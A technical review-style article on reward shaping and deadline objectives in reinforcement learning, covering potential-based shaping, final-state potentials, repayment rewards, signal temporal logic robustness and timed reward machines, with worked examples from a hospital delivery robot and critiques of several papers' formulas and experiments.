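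The robot can't change $\Phi(s_0)$, because that is the potential of its starting state. In a task that never ends, with $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded potentials, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof of this. Because the change is the same for every policy, the whole ranking stays the same, even among bad policies, so shaping can't turn a well-specified reward into a misspecified one.

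The 1999 theorem also has a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. An added reward that depends only on the transition must be potential-based, apart from a rescaling of the whole reward, if it is to preserve the best policies for every environment and original reward. Other progress rewards may be harmless in one building, but the designer would have to check them against that building's lifts and corridors.

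### A chain with three steps and a deadline

To illustrate the cancellation, suppose an agent starts three squares from its goal and can move one square closer or stay put at each step. The deadline is step 5, when the agent receives a reward of 10 if it is at the goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that reward is worth $0.9^4 \times 10 = 6.561$ at the start. The potential is minus the distance to the goal.

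| Path | Shaping rewards at steps 1 to 5 | Return with correct shaping | Return with the plain drop in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes at once | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0, 0 | 9.561 | 9.271 |
| Waits one step first | 0.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0 | 9.561 | 9.000 |
| Waits two steps first | 0.3, 0.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 9.561 | 8.756 |

With correct shaping, every on-time path earns 6.561 plus 3 from the starting potential. An agent that waits in the first square gets $0.9 \times (-3) + 3 = 0.3$, which exactly makes up for what it loses by delaying the larger rewards for progress. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* therefore warns against saying that a loop earns no shaping reward, because the steps of a loop can all earn something, and waiting is a loop of one step.

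The last column shows the result when the designer leaves out $\gamma$ and gives one point for each square gained. Discounting then makes earlier progress worth more, so the agent should set off at once.

Omitting the factor of $\gamma$ can change the hospital robot's route. Suppose the reward of 1 for an on-time delivery comes at minute 30, $\gamma$ is 0.99 per minute, and plain progress rewards total $w$, spread evenly over the whole route. If the lift stalls just short of the ward's floor, the robot has already collected nearly all of its progress rewards. The robot then does better by taking the lift than the ramp once $w$ exceeds about 2.2. A designer who gives one point per metre on a 200-metre route and 50 points for the delivery has set $w$ to $200/50 = 4$. With the factor of $\gamma$ included, no choice of $w$ would change the robot's route.

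Potential-based shaping also preserves any advantage the original reward gives to finishing early. If the agent in the chain received its reward of 10 on arrival instead of at step 5, the unshaped returns for arriving at steps 3, 4 and 5 would be 8.1, 7.29 and 6.561. Shaping adds 3 to each, so the differences between them stay the same.

### What to do with the last potential

A task with a deadline ends after a fixed number of steps, so $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't shrink to zero. Unlike the starting state, the final state depends on what the agent did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this term can reverse the agent's choice. From one state, an agent can step to an ending with a reward of 100 or to one with no reward. If the designer gives the worthless ending a potential of 1,000 and the good one a potential of 10, the agent compares $1000\gamma$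 with $100 + 10\gamma$ and picks the worthless ending whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.1.

With a deadline, the leftover potential rewards the robot for ending close to the ward even when it fails to deliver on time. Suppose one route goes through a fire door that is open on 60% of trips. When the door is shut, the robot is still 80 metres from the ward at minute 30. A second route succeeds on only 50% of trips, but its failures leave the robot 5 metres away. An on-time delivery earns 1, $\gamma$ is 1, and the potential is minus the distance in hundreds of metres. Leaving out the starting potential, which is the same for both routes, the first route is worth $0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.28$ and the second $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.475$. The robot therefore takes the less reliable route, although being 5 metres away at the deadline is no more use to the patient than being 80 metres away.

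Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when time runs out. A place where an episode can end still has its usual potential when the robot passes through it earlier. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains intuitively that each step's shaping reward adds a potential that the next step subtracts, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential.

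An agent in the chain that never moves now gets 0.3 at each of the first four steps and 3 at the fifth, when its potential jumps from −3 to 0. Discounted, these rewards sum to exactly 3. An agent that sets off earns the same discounted total from shaping, so the gap between an on-time path and a late one is still 6.561, as it was without shaping. The reward of 3 at the moment of failure may alarm an engineer reading the log. Adding 3 to every potential except the final zero makes the log easier to read, because progress then earns points and the agent loses them all when the episode ends.

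The same square now has a potential of −3 at step 4 and 0 at step 5, so the agent needs the remaining time in its state to predict the last shaping reward. If the state already includes a clock for the deadline, nothing needs to be added.

Zero is the only potential that is safe to give every ending whether $\gamma$ is 1 or less. With $\gamma = 1$, any shared constant works, as Grześ confirms with a separate proof for tasks that end in a goal state. With $\gamma$ below 1, a positive constant $C$ contributes $\gamma^N C$, which is larger the sooner the episode ends, so the agent again gains by finishing early.

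The rule doesn't apply at a training cut-off, where the learning target still includes an estimate of future reward. Shaping lowers that estimate by $\Phi(s')$, so the shaping reward has to keep its $\gamma\Phi(s')$ term to cancel the reduction. Setting the potential to zero there biases the learning target by $-\gamma\Phi(s')$.

### How much help is left for the learner

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a drawback of setting the final potential to zero. If only reaching the goal earns a reward, all attempts that start from the same state and miss the goal get the same return, however close they came, just as they would without shaping. The paper's method therefore leaves the final potentials as they are and gives up the guarantee.

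Correct shaping does little for an algorithm that learns only from whole returns. From any state $s$ onwards, the shaped return is the original return minus $\Phi(s)$, whatever the agent does next, so shaping doesn't change how actions in that state compare. Shaping does help an algorithm that corrects its estimates after every step. In the first square of the chain, such an algorithm receives 1.2 for moving and 0.3 for waiting, long before it first reaches the goal.

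Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent that receives shaping rewards and starts with all its estimates at zero makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with each action's estimate equal to the potential of the state. The potential is thus a first guess at how good each state is, and experience gradually overrides it. A poor guess slows learning but does not change what the agent eventually learns, provided that it keeps trying all the actions.

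Some designers of deadline tasks use the method without relying on the theorem. *Learning Selective Merge Policies for Deadline-Constrained Coded Caching via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that merges queued data requests into shared broadcasts before the requests expire. The paper notes that the theorem holds exactly only for an idealised, fully observed task that continues indefinitely. It treats the shaping reward as a heuristic and tunes its weight on validation data. This is an honest use of shaping, but the designer then has to test whether the agent still ranks policies as intended.

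### Potentials that depend on the time left

Distance alone is a crude measure of how well a delivery is going, because it leaves out the remaining time. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the potential may also depend on time:

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t).$$

Here $t$ is when the agent arrived in $s$, and $t'$ is when it arrives in $s'$. Each potential must keep the value it had when the agent arrived. If the designer recalculated $\Phi(s)$ before subtracting it, the amount subtracted would no longer match the amount added, and the sum wouldn't telescope.

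Devlin and Kudenko tested this with potentials that carried no useful information. An agent had to get through a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the exit. Every time it entered a square, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50. The agent took longer to learn than one without shaping, but it still learned the 41-step route. Some researchers had previously believed that an agent couldn't settle on a policy until its shaping rewards stopped changing.

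Their proof uses an infinite sum, in which the final term vanishes by itself. With a deadline, $\Phi(s,T)$ must still be 0 for every state $s$. Grześ states that his analysis also covers changing potentials.

The best potential for speeding up learning is the true value of each state under the best policy, which Grześ attributes to the 1999 paper and later work. For an on-time objective, this value is proportional to the probability of still arriving by the deadline. In the chain, with $\gamma = 1$ and $n$ steps left, it is

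$$\Phi(d,n) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } d \le n \text{ and } n > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the goal. The agent can now wait for two steps without gaining or losing anything. If it waits a third time, it has two steps left for three squares, and it immediately loses 10. This potential never pays more for moving than for waiting while there is slack, whereas minus the distance pays for progress now and evens things out later. It also gives the agent no hint of which way to go until a mistake has made the deadline unreachable.

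The designer of a real robot doesn't know these probabilities, but a rough estimate from the distance and the robot's top speed would be enough, because errors in the potential don't affect the ranking. The estimate for each state and remaining time stays fixed during training, so it is an ordinary potential on the time-augmented state, and Wiewiora's equivalence applies. Devlin and Kudenko show that the equivalence fails when a state's potential changes during training, because no initial value estimates can reproduce the effect of those changes.

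According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method in 2015 to convert any progress reward into a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can still change the best policy.

### Does potential-based shaping favour the earliest finish?

Liu and colleagues argue that rewarding progress encourages the agent to finish as soon as possible, and that designers who want an on-time objective need a different kind of reward. They use the same chain, with three squares to cover and five steps to do it. Their shaped reward is 10 at step 5 if the agent is at the goal, and at all other times it is the drop in distance to the goal since the previous step. They conclude that the agent earns the most reward by moving at every step.

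With $\gamma = 1$, the value the paper uses to define a good deadline reward, an agent that arrives at step 3 earns 3 for progress and 10 at the end, a total of 13. Arriving at step 4 also earns 13, so going at once has no advantage over waiting one step. Arriving at step 5 earns only 12, because at that step the formula gives the 10 in place of the progress reward for the last move instead of adding the two. If it added them, all three paths would earn 13.

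With $\gamma$ below 1, their formula does favour the earliest finish, for the reason shown in the last column of the chain table. But the plain drop in distance is then not potential-based, because it lacks the factor of $\gamma$. In both cases the problem is in the formula, and the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell still holds.

Grześ had already discussed the mistake of dropping the last shaping term. In his 2010 doctoral thesis, he proposed setting the shaping reward for the final step to zero. In his 2017 paper, which Liu and colleagues cite, he explains that this doesn't work because it leaves the potential of the second-to-last state uncancelled. An agent that arrives at step 5 loses a point because it was one square away at step 4, with a potential of −1.

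Their concern is more justified for agents partway through training. The theorem compares total returns, which an agent learns only gradually. In the first square, the agent receives a larger reward for moving than for waiting, so it may learn to hurry before it learns that the difference evens out. If training stops early, or a neural network estimates the values badly, the agent may keep hurrying.

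### Progress rewards that the agent pays back

Liu and colleagues propose a reward function that subtracts all progress rewards after the agent arrives. Until then, the agent earns the drop in distance at every step, and it earns 10 when it first arrives. The function then subtracts the progress rewards bit by bit over the remaining steps, or all at once if the agent arrives exactly at the deadline. Every on-time path should therefore earn 10 in total.

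The instalments don't quite add up as the paper defines them. If $\Sigma$ is the sum of the progress rewards before arrival, the charge at each later step $t$ is

$$\frac{\Sigma}{T - t + 1}.$$

An agent that arrives at step 3 of the chain has earned two progress rewards of 1, so $\Sigma = 2$. It receives its 10, then loses $2/2 = 1$ at step 4 and $2/1 = 2$ at step 5. The deductions exceed the progress rewards by 1, so its total is 9. Keeping the divisor at its step-4 value of 2 would make both deductions 1 and the total 10. Dividing only the amount not yet deducted by the number of steps left would give the same result.

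The difference is small when the agent arrives with little time left, but it grows with the number of steps remaining. If the program recalculated the divisor each time, an agent that arrived with 18 steps left would give back about 3.5 times its progress rewards, so the reward would favour finishing late.

Another problem is that this reward doesn't treat all failures alike. An agent that ends one square short of the goal keeps the 2 points it has earned, while one that never moves gets 0. A policy that arrives on half of its attempts and otherwise never moves therefore earns 5 on average, while one that arrives on 45% and otherwise stops one square short earns 5.6, so the policy that misses the deadline more often scores higher. Liu and colleagues' definition of a reward that encourages meeting the deadline allows this, because it requires only that all policies that always succeed earn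 the same. Even a reward of zero everywhere would meet this requirement.

Their revised reward fixes the problem. Before arrival, the agent now loses its current distance to the goal at each step, and it gets these charges refunded after arriving. If it collides or hasn't arrived by the deadline, it gets the refund along with a penalty of 10. The totals for the chain are:

| Outcome | Original, divisor recalculated | Original, divisor fixed | Revised, divisor recalculated | Revised, divisor fixed |
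|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives at step 3 | 9 | 10 | 11.5 | 10 |
| Arrives at step 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Arrives at step 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ends one square short | 2 | 2 | −10 | −10 |

The choice of divisor matters more with the revised reward, because recalculating the divisor gives back more reward than was deducted. With 30 steps instead of five, the agent could exploit this by waiting at the start for 18 steps to build up deductions, then arriving at step 21. This would earn about 114, the most possible, compared with about 19 for setting off at once.

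With the divisor fixed, every on-time episode totals 10 and every other episode totals −10. If $P$ is a policy's probability of arriving safely on time and $\gamma$ is 1, its value is

$$V = 10P - 10(1-P) = 20P - 10.$$

So the policy with the highest value also has the highest chance of meeting the deadline, and the on-time objective is intact.

Liu and colleagues' reward is in effect a special case of potential-based shaping, although they present it as an alternative. The potential is the running total of progress rewards that the agent hasn't yet returned. It starts at zero, changes at each step by the amount the agent receives or returns, and ends at zero. With $\gamma = 1$, those changes are exactly the shaping rewards. The revised version meets Grześ's condition, but the original breaks it on late paths, where it fails because the total isn't zero when time runs out.

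### The extra state that repayment requires

The deductions depend on the rewards the agent received earlier, so two robots in the same place with the same time left may lose different amounts. To make the process Markov again, Liu and colleagues define an enlarged model, *R-MDP*, whose state consists of the ordinary state, the remaining time, a list of all rewards received so far, and a flag for whether the agent has reached the goal.

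They compare this with an older approach that keeps the whole history of states. For a system with three state variables and a deadline of 30 steps, that history would contain 90 numbers, while the list of rewards contains 30. If each instalment is the balance still owed divided by the steps left, the agent can calculate it from the balance and the remaining time, so it doesn't need the list. Ordinary potential-based shaping, with minus the distance as the potential, needs only the remaining time.

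The repayment scheme does offer more freedom. Liu and colleagues point out that any other progress reward can replace the drop in distance. Even a reward for every metre gained, with no penalty for metres lost, would be harmless, because the shuttling robot would have to return whatever it had collected. A designer who already has a useful progress reward that doesn't fit the potential-based form can keep it by adding one number to the state.

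### From value to a guaranteed success rate

The formula $V = 20P - 10$ also implies that if a policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, its chance of meeting the deadline is within $\varepsilon/20$ of the best possible. Liu and colleagues combine this with *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning theory, which bounds how much experience an algorithm needs to get close to the best answer with high probability. In their example, if a policy's value is within 1 of the best with 95% probability, its success rate is within 5 percentage points of the best with the same probability.

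They get such a bound on the value using an algorithm called delayed Gaussian process Q-learning. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, and the number of small regions needed to cover the state space, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure.

The guarantee is relative to the best available policy, so if that policy meets the deadline on 40% of attempts, a learned policy that does so on 35% satisfies the guarantee. The number of regions usually grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the list of past rewards adds one variable for every step up to the deadline. An amount of experience polynomial in the number of regions can therefore still be far more than any robot could gather.

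The proof also has a gap. The existing sample bound is for endless tasks with $\gamma$ below 1, and it contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is infinite at $\gamma = 1$. Liu and colleagues replace that factor with the range of possible returns. This is reasonable as far as the factor measures how large the values can get. But bounds of this kind usually also rely on discounting to shrink errors from one update to the next, and Liu and colleagues don't separately show that the errors still shrink without it.

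They tested the guarantee on a simulated motor with six possible control inputs and a deadline of 100 steps. The success rate peaked after the seventh of 50 training episodes, when the agent succeeded from 49 of 50 random starting points (98%). Since no policy can exceed 100%, they count this as confirmation that the agent came within 5 percentage points of the best possible success rate. But with only 50 starting points, the result is also statistically compatible with a true success rate of 90%. The rate also fluctuated after the peak, so it depends on when training stops.

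### Tests against two other rewards

For their main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained agents with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous controls, on two simulated systems. One is a motor that has to turn to a target angle. The other is a rigid body, such as a satellite, that has to reach a target orientation. They compared their repayment reward with a temporal-logic reward, which scores how well a path satisfies a formal timed rule, and with a reward based on the distances to the target and the obstacle. The percentages of test cases in which the agent met the deadline safely were:

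| Task | Deadline (steps) | Repayment | Temporal logic | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, with obstacle | 15 | 86.5 | 76.1 | 5.9 |
| Motor, with obstacle | 20 | 96.7 | 94.8 | 9.4 |
| Motor, with obstacle | 30 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 16.0 |
| Orientation, no obstacle | 15 | 63.6 | 51.5 | 8.8 |
| Orientation, no obstacle | 20 | 81.6 | 76.1 | 7.8 |
| Orientation, no obstacle | 30 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 10.2 |
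| Orientation, with obstacle | 15 | 62.7 | 54.0 | 7.0 |
| Orientation, with obstacle | 20 | 81.0 | 70.4 | 7.9 |
| Orientation, with obstacle | 30 | 97.2 | 93.8 | 9.0 |

The repayment reward did best in all nine settings. Its lead over the temporal-logic reward, which Liu and colleagues say encourages earliness, shrank as the deadline lengthened in two of the three tasks. In the orientation task with an obstacle, the lead was larger at 20 steps than at 15. Liu and colleagues give one figure per setting and no spread across repeated training runs, so it's hard to know how meaningful a difference of two or three points is.

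The obstacle in the orientation task is also a weaker test than it seems, because it lies entirely inside the target. The target is a ball of radius 0.8 around the origin, and the obstacle is a ball of radius 0.3 centred 0.2 from the origin. An agent approaching from outside would normally reach the target before it met the obstacle, so the main danger is drifting into the obstacle afterwards. This may be why adding the obstacle barely changed the repayment agent's results.

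The distance reward's poor results can't be due only to its ignoring the deadline, which is the explanation Liu and colleagues give. With 30 steps, the other two agents turned the motor safely to its target almost every time, while the distance agent did so in 16% of cases. It probably hadn't learned the task properly. Its results also can't count against potential-based shaping, because a reward based on distance has the potential-based form only if the designer builds it that way.

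The repayment agent differed from the others in its observations as well as its reward, because it could see the remaining time and its past rewards. The temporal-logic agent learned slightly faster on the motor at 30 steps, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the enlarged state slowed their repayment agent down. This implies that the temporal-logic agent observed only the motor's three original variables. Some or all of the repayment agent's advantage at short deadlines could therefore come from observing the remaining time.

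An experiment could test whether the repayments help by comparing the repayment agent with one that also observes the remaining time, receives 10 at the deadline if it has arrived safely, and gets potential-based shaping with the factor of $\gamma$ and a final potential of zero. In theory, both agents have the same best policy, but the second has a smaller state. If the second agent did as well in practice, designers could drop the repayments and the list of past rewards. Worse performance would be evidence that repaying progress rewards over several steps makes learning easier, which the theory doesn't predict.

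## Writing deadlines as timed rules

Designers wrote all the rewards described so far by hand, and small mistakes, such as a missing $\gamma$ or a divisor recalculated at every step, changed which policy scored best. A designer can instead write the deadline as a rule in a formal language and have a program compute the reward from it. The rule can be a logical formula about the robot's whole path or a small automaton that changes state as events happen.

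### A deadline as a formula

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the robot is less than 1 metre from the door". Besides "and" ($\wedge$), "or" and "not" ($\neg$), it has operators with time windows. $F_{[a,b]}\,\phi$ ("finally") is true if $\phi$ holds at some moment between $a$ and $b$, and $G_{[a,b]}\,\phi$ ("globally") is true if $\phi$ holds at every moment between them. For the hospital robot, "reach the ward by minute 30 and never have an accident" becomes

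$$F_{[0,30]}\,\text{ward} \;\wedge\; G_{[0,30]}\,\neg\text{unsafe}.$$

Writing $F_{[30,30]}\,\text{ward}$ instead would require the robot to be at the ward at exactly minute 30. If the safety rule should end when the robot arrives, the designer also needs the "until" operator. The requirements that were easy to confuse in plain English therefore have different formulas.

A path either satisfies the formula or doesn't, but STL also has a score for how clearly it does so, the *robustness degree*. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, were early to use it in reinforcement learning. An inequality scores the margin by which it holds, which is negative if it fails. "And" and $G$ take the minimum of the scores they cover, "or" and $F$ take the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. Let $w_t$ be how many metres the robot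 is past the ward door at step $t$, and let $c_t$ be its distance to the nearest person, less the 1 metre that it has to keep. With a deadline of $T$, the score is

$$r = \min\Big\{\max_{0 \le t \le T} w_t,\; \min_{0 \le t \le T} c_t\Big\}.$$

A positive score means success. This is close to the reach-avoid margin with its sign reversed, except that safety counts right up to $T$. Take two paths with a deadline at step 5:

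| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early path, $w_t$ | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | maximum, 0.5 |
| Early path, $c_t$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | minimum, 1 |
| Late path, $w_t$ | −5 | −5 | −4.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | maximum, 1.5 |
| Late path, $c_t$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | minimum, 1 |

The early path scores 0.5 and the late path scores 1, because the late robot goes further in, even though it enters on the last permitted step.

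The robot may still rush. If nobody were nearby, a robot that set off at once at 2 metres per step could be 5 metres past the door by step 5, for a score of 5. It would use all its slack to go deeper into the ward, which has no benefit. Capping $w_t$ at half a metre would remove this incentive.

Aksaray and colleagues observed the preference for depth in a simulated grid of 36 squares, where an agent had seven steps to reach a block of four squares in the far corner. When they trained it to maximise the probability of success, it succeeded in 99.9% of 1,000 test runs, with an average robustness of 0.52. An agent trained to maximise robustness instead headed for the innermost square, so it always succeeded and its robustness averaged 1.50.

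Robustness can still be the better training signal. In a harder test, the agent had to keep visiting two squares, each at least once in every window of two steps. After 2,000 training episodes, it succeeded in 93.6% of runs when trained on robustness and in 73.2% when trained on the probability of success. Aksaray and colleagues explain that robustness scores a near miss higher than a wide one, whereas an agent trained on success alone has to search more or less at random until it first succeeds.

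### Paying the score at every step

A path's robustness is known only at the end, but Q-learning needs a reward after each step and adds those rewards up. To turn the maximum into a sum, Aksaray and colleagues use the approximation

$$\max(x_1,\dots,x_n) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta x_i},$$

which is too high by at most $\log(n)/\beta$. They then drop the logarithm and pay the agent $e^{\beta x}$ at each step. When the aim is the probability of reaching a target, $x$ is 1 inside the target and 0 outside.

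This sum grows with every step that the agent spends in the target, so it rewards early arrival. The sum includes both minute 0 and minute 30, so a robot that takes the lift, arrives at minute 10 and stays there collects $e^\beta$ 21 times. A robot that takes the ramp arrives at minute 25 and collects it six times. The lift stalls on one trip in five, so the expected counts are 16.8 for the lift and 6 for the ramp, and the lift has the higher expected reward for every $\beta$ above zero. Liu and colleagues may have meant something like this when they wrote that their temporal-logic reward encourages earliness.

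The result contradicts a theorem in the same paper. The theorem puts the learned policy's success probability within $\log(T+1)/\beta$ of the best possible for a rule like this one, which is about 7 percentage points at $T=30$ and $\beta = 50$, the value in the experiments, but the lift falls 20 points short. The error is in the step that drops the logarithm. Aksaray and colleagues argue that this can't change the best policy because the logarithm is increasing, but that only guarantees the same ranking for single paths, not for averages over many paths. With the logarithm kept inside the average, the ramp would score about 1.04 and the lift 0.86.

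A designer can make the reward dense without this bias by rewarding only changes in the score. The program tracks the largest $w_t$ and the smallest $c_t$ so far, uses the lower of the two as the current score, and gives the robot the change in that score as its reward at each step. With $\gamma = 1$, the rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one, regardless of when the robot arrived.

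### Flags instead of histories

The state has to include the running maximum and minimum, or the reward would depend on something the robot can't observe. Other rules need more memory. Suppose the robot must reach the ward by minute 27 and then stay there for three minutes while a nurse unloads it, written $F_{[0,27]}\,G_{[0,3]}\,\text{ward}$. Whether the robot has just met this rule depends on its last four positions.

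Aksaray and colleagues put the recent history itself into the state. With 1,000 places in the hospital, four positions give $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion, combinations. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, replace the history with one number, a *flag*, for each inner rule. For "at every moment in the window", the flag climbs towards 1 while the robot is in the ward and falls to 0 when it leaves. For "at some moment in the window", it jumps to 1 on a visit and then counts down. (Their printed update rule has the minimum and maximum the wrong way round, which would push the flags out of range, but the description makes the intention clear.)

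The flag for the unloading rule has four possible values, so 4,000 states are enough. The test with two squares to revisit used a grid of 16 squares, and each rule covered three steps. Two flags with three values each give 144 states. Recording every three-step history would take 4,096 states, or 676 if the table leaves out impossible moves.

Flags don't replace the remaining time in the state, however. Aksaray and colleagues note that the best action in a given place may differ between the first step and the last, but the policy they learn ignores the time left. Venkataraman and colleagues do the same and keep the exponential reward at every step, so their method also favours early arrival. To get the on-time objective, a designer would have to add the remaining time back to the state, which multiplies the 4,000 states by about 30, and stop rewarding time spent in the target.

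### Automata with clocks

A *reward machine* is a small automaton that runs alongside the environment. It changes state when an event occurs, such as the robot collecting a parcel, and its current state and transitions determine the reward. An ordinary reward machine records the order of events but not the time between them. *About Time* (Majumdar, Raha and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to make a *timed reward machine*.

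All the clocks start at zero and run at the same speed. A transition may have a *guard*, which is a condition on the clocks such as $x \le 30$, and it may *reset* some clocks to zero. The hospital deadline needs only one clock, $x$, which never resets. When the robot delivers the parcel, the machine moves to its end state and gives a reward of 1 if $x \le 30$ and 0 otherwise.

The agent also gets *delay actions*. At each decision, it chooses a waiting time $d$ and an ordinary action. It waits $d$ time units and then takes the action, which lasts one unit, so every clock advances by $d+1$.

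Majumdar and colleagues restore the Markov property by combining the machine with the environment in a *product MDP*, whose state consists of the environment's state, the machine's state and the clock readings. All readings above the largest number in any guard count as one value, because they satisfy the same guards. For the hospital, this gives 32 readings for each of 1,000 places, about as many entries as in the table with remaining time, and for the same reason. With whole-number clocks, the product is finite, so it has a best policy that depends only on the current product state, and Q-learning converges to it under the usual conditions.

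The main example is a taxi in heavy traffic. The taxi has to pick up a passenger while clock $y$ reads at most 14 and then drive to a destination, and it earns more for slow moves. A move counts as slow if clock $x$ reads more than 1 when the move is complete, so $x$ presumably resets at each move. With whole-number clocks, a slow move takes at least two units, one to wait and one to drive. If the passenger is nine actions away, counting the pick-up, the taxi can do five slowly and must do the other four at full speed, since $5 \times 2 + 4 = 14$. The deadline limits how much extra reward the taxi can earn by driving slowly, and the taxi has no reason to be early.

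If clocks can take any value, the same rule has a loophole. Each drive takes one unit, so waiting a hundredth of a unit beforehand makes $x$ greater than 1. The taxi could then make all nine moves in 9.09 units, which is almost full speed, and the rule would still count them as slow. A guard of $x \ge 2$ would close the loophole.

With continuous clocks, there may also be no best policy. In another of their examples, the agent must wait for more than zero time but loses reward for as long as it waits. Halving any delay increases the return, which approaches 11.3 but never reaches it. Majumdar and colleagues therefore look for policies whose returns are arbitrarily close to the limit, and restrict the search to delays near the whole-number boundaries of the guards.

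### Discounting inside the permitted window

To explain how their returns work, Majumdar and colleagues compare two paths through a small environment. Both wait for two units at the start, at a cost of 2 per unit, then make a move that earns 5. Both later make a final move that earns 10, and both finish at time 6. They differ in where they spend one remaining unit of waiting. The first path spends it in a place where waiting costs 1, and the second in a place where it costs 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are

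$$5 - 2(1 + 0.9) - 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 \times 10 \approx 6.4$$

$$5 - 2(1 + 0.9) + 0.9^4 \times (10 - 4) \approx 5.1.$$

The first path has the higher return because its wait carries a smaller penalty. But the final reward of 10 is multiplied by $0.9^5$ on the first path and $0.9^4$ on the second, although the agent earns it at the same time on both. The formula discounts each reward back to the moment when the agent decided to wait, so a wait just before the last move doesn't reduce the value of that move's reward. Without waiting penalties, the second path would have the higher return, 11.6 to 10.9.

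A guard makes a late delivery worthless but doesn't change the preference for earlier rewards within the window. In the hospital machine, the robot still takes the unreliable lift when $\gamma$ is below about 0.985 per minute, the same threshold as before. The designer can remove the preference for earlier rewards by setting $\gamma$ to 1.

The machine could also record the delivery and give the reward only when $x = 30$, so that every on-time delivery is rewarded at the same moment. This doesn't work with the formula above. A robot that arrived at minute 12 would choose a delay of 17 minutes followed by a final action, but the formula would discount its reward by only 12 minutes. The designer would have to discount the reward over the delay as well.

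### Experiments with timed machines

Majumdar and colleagues tested Q-learning with timed machines on the taxi task and on Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent had to visit three goals in order without falling into a hole. They set $\gamma$ to 0.999 and averaged each result over ten runs.

Delay actions multiply the agent's choices, so the agent also learns from imagined cases, a method called *counterfactual imagining*. After each real step, the program uses the known machine to calculate what would have happened with other clock readings and delays. The method raised returns considerably on both tasks and shortened the episodes.

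The experiments also compared different treatments of time. On the taxi task, the version that picks delays near whole-number boundaries had the highest returns, since it could wait just long enough to satisfy guards such as $y > 1$. An ordinary reward machine led to the shortest episodes, but its agent broke several timing rules by going too fast. That agent had no delay actions, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of being able to wait. Both comparisons use returns and episode lengths, which don't show how often the agents met their deadlines.

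### Two other machines and what they can express

Continuous-time reward machines are a different idea, despite the similar name. In *Continuous-Time Reward Machines*, a 2025 conference paper, Falah, Guha and Trivedi use the machine's state to set how long actions take. In one example, a vehicle collects medical supplies from a depot and takes them to a hospital, and its average crossing times at junctions change once it has them on board. The actual times follow an exponential distribution, which is memoryless. If a junction takes five minutes on average, the expected wait is still five more minutes for a vehicle that has already been there for 20.

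These machines have no clocks or guards, so they can't represent a deadline. The vehicle earns 1 at the hospital, discounted by $e^{-\alpha t}$ for the elapsed time $t$, so the objective is to arrive as early as possible. Falah and colleagues also extend potential-based shaping to steps of varying duration by replacing the discount factor $\gamma$ with $e^{-\alpha t}$. Like ordinary potential-based shaping, this version preserves the preference for arriving early.

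*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) introduced *quantitative reward monitors*, which compute a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1. The paper's logic has "next", "until" and "release", which it uses to define "eventually" and "always", but the paper leaves "within $t$ steps" to future work. A designer can still express a deadline by ending the episode at minute 30, so that "eventually" means "by minute 30", or by writing out "at the ward now, or at the next step, or at the one after that" and so on for 31 terms.

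A monitor stores running minimums and maximums in registers and gives the current degree of satisfaction as the reward at every step. If the episode runs to minute 30, this favours early arrival, as the exponential rewards do. If the episode ends on delivery, it favours not delivering. Suppose the degree of satisfaction for "at the ward" rises from 0 at the depot to 1 at the ward. A robot that stops just short, at 0.95, collects a total reward of 17.1 over the next 18 minutes, while completing the delivery would have given it a single reward of 1. Rewarding only changes in the register would fix both problems.

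The monitors also have a safety veto. Once the agent breaks a safety rule, it receives a fixed amount of zero or less at each step for the rest of the episode, instead of its usual rewards. But the veto doesn't take back earlier rewards. If the robot received its whole reward on delivery at minute 12 and hit a patient at minute 14, a veto with a fixed amount of zero would not reduce its total reward.

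| Method | Can it state "by minute 30"? | Source of a preference for earliness |
|---|---|---|
| Signal temporal logic | Yes, with a time window | Adding up a score at every step |
| Timed reward machine | Yes, with a guard | Discounting and waiting costs |
| Continuous-time reward machine | No | Discounting by elapsed time |
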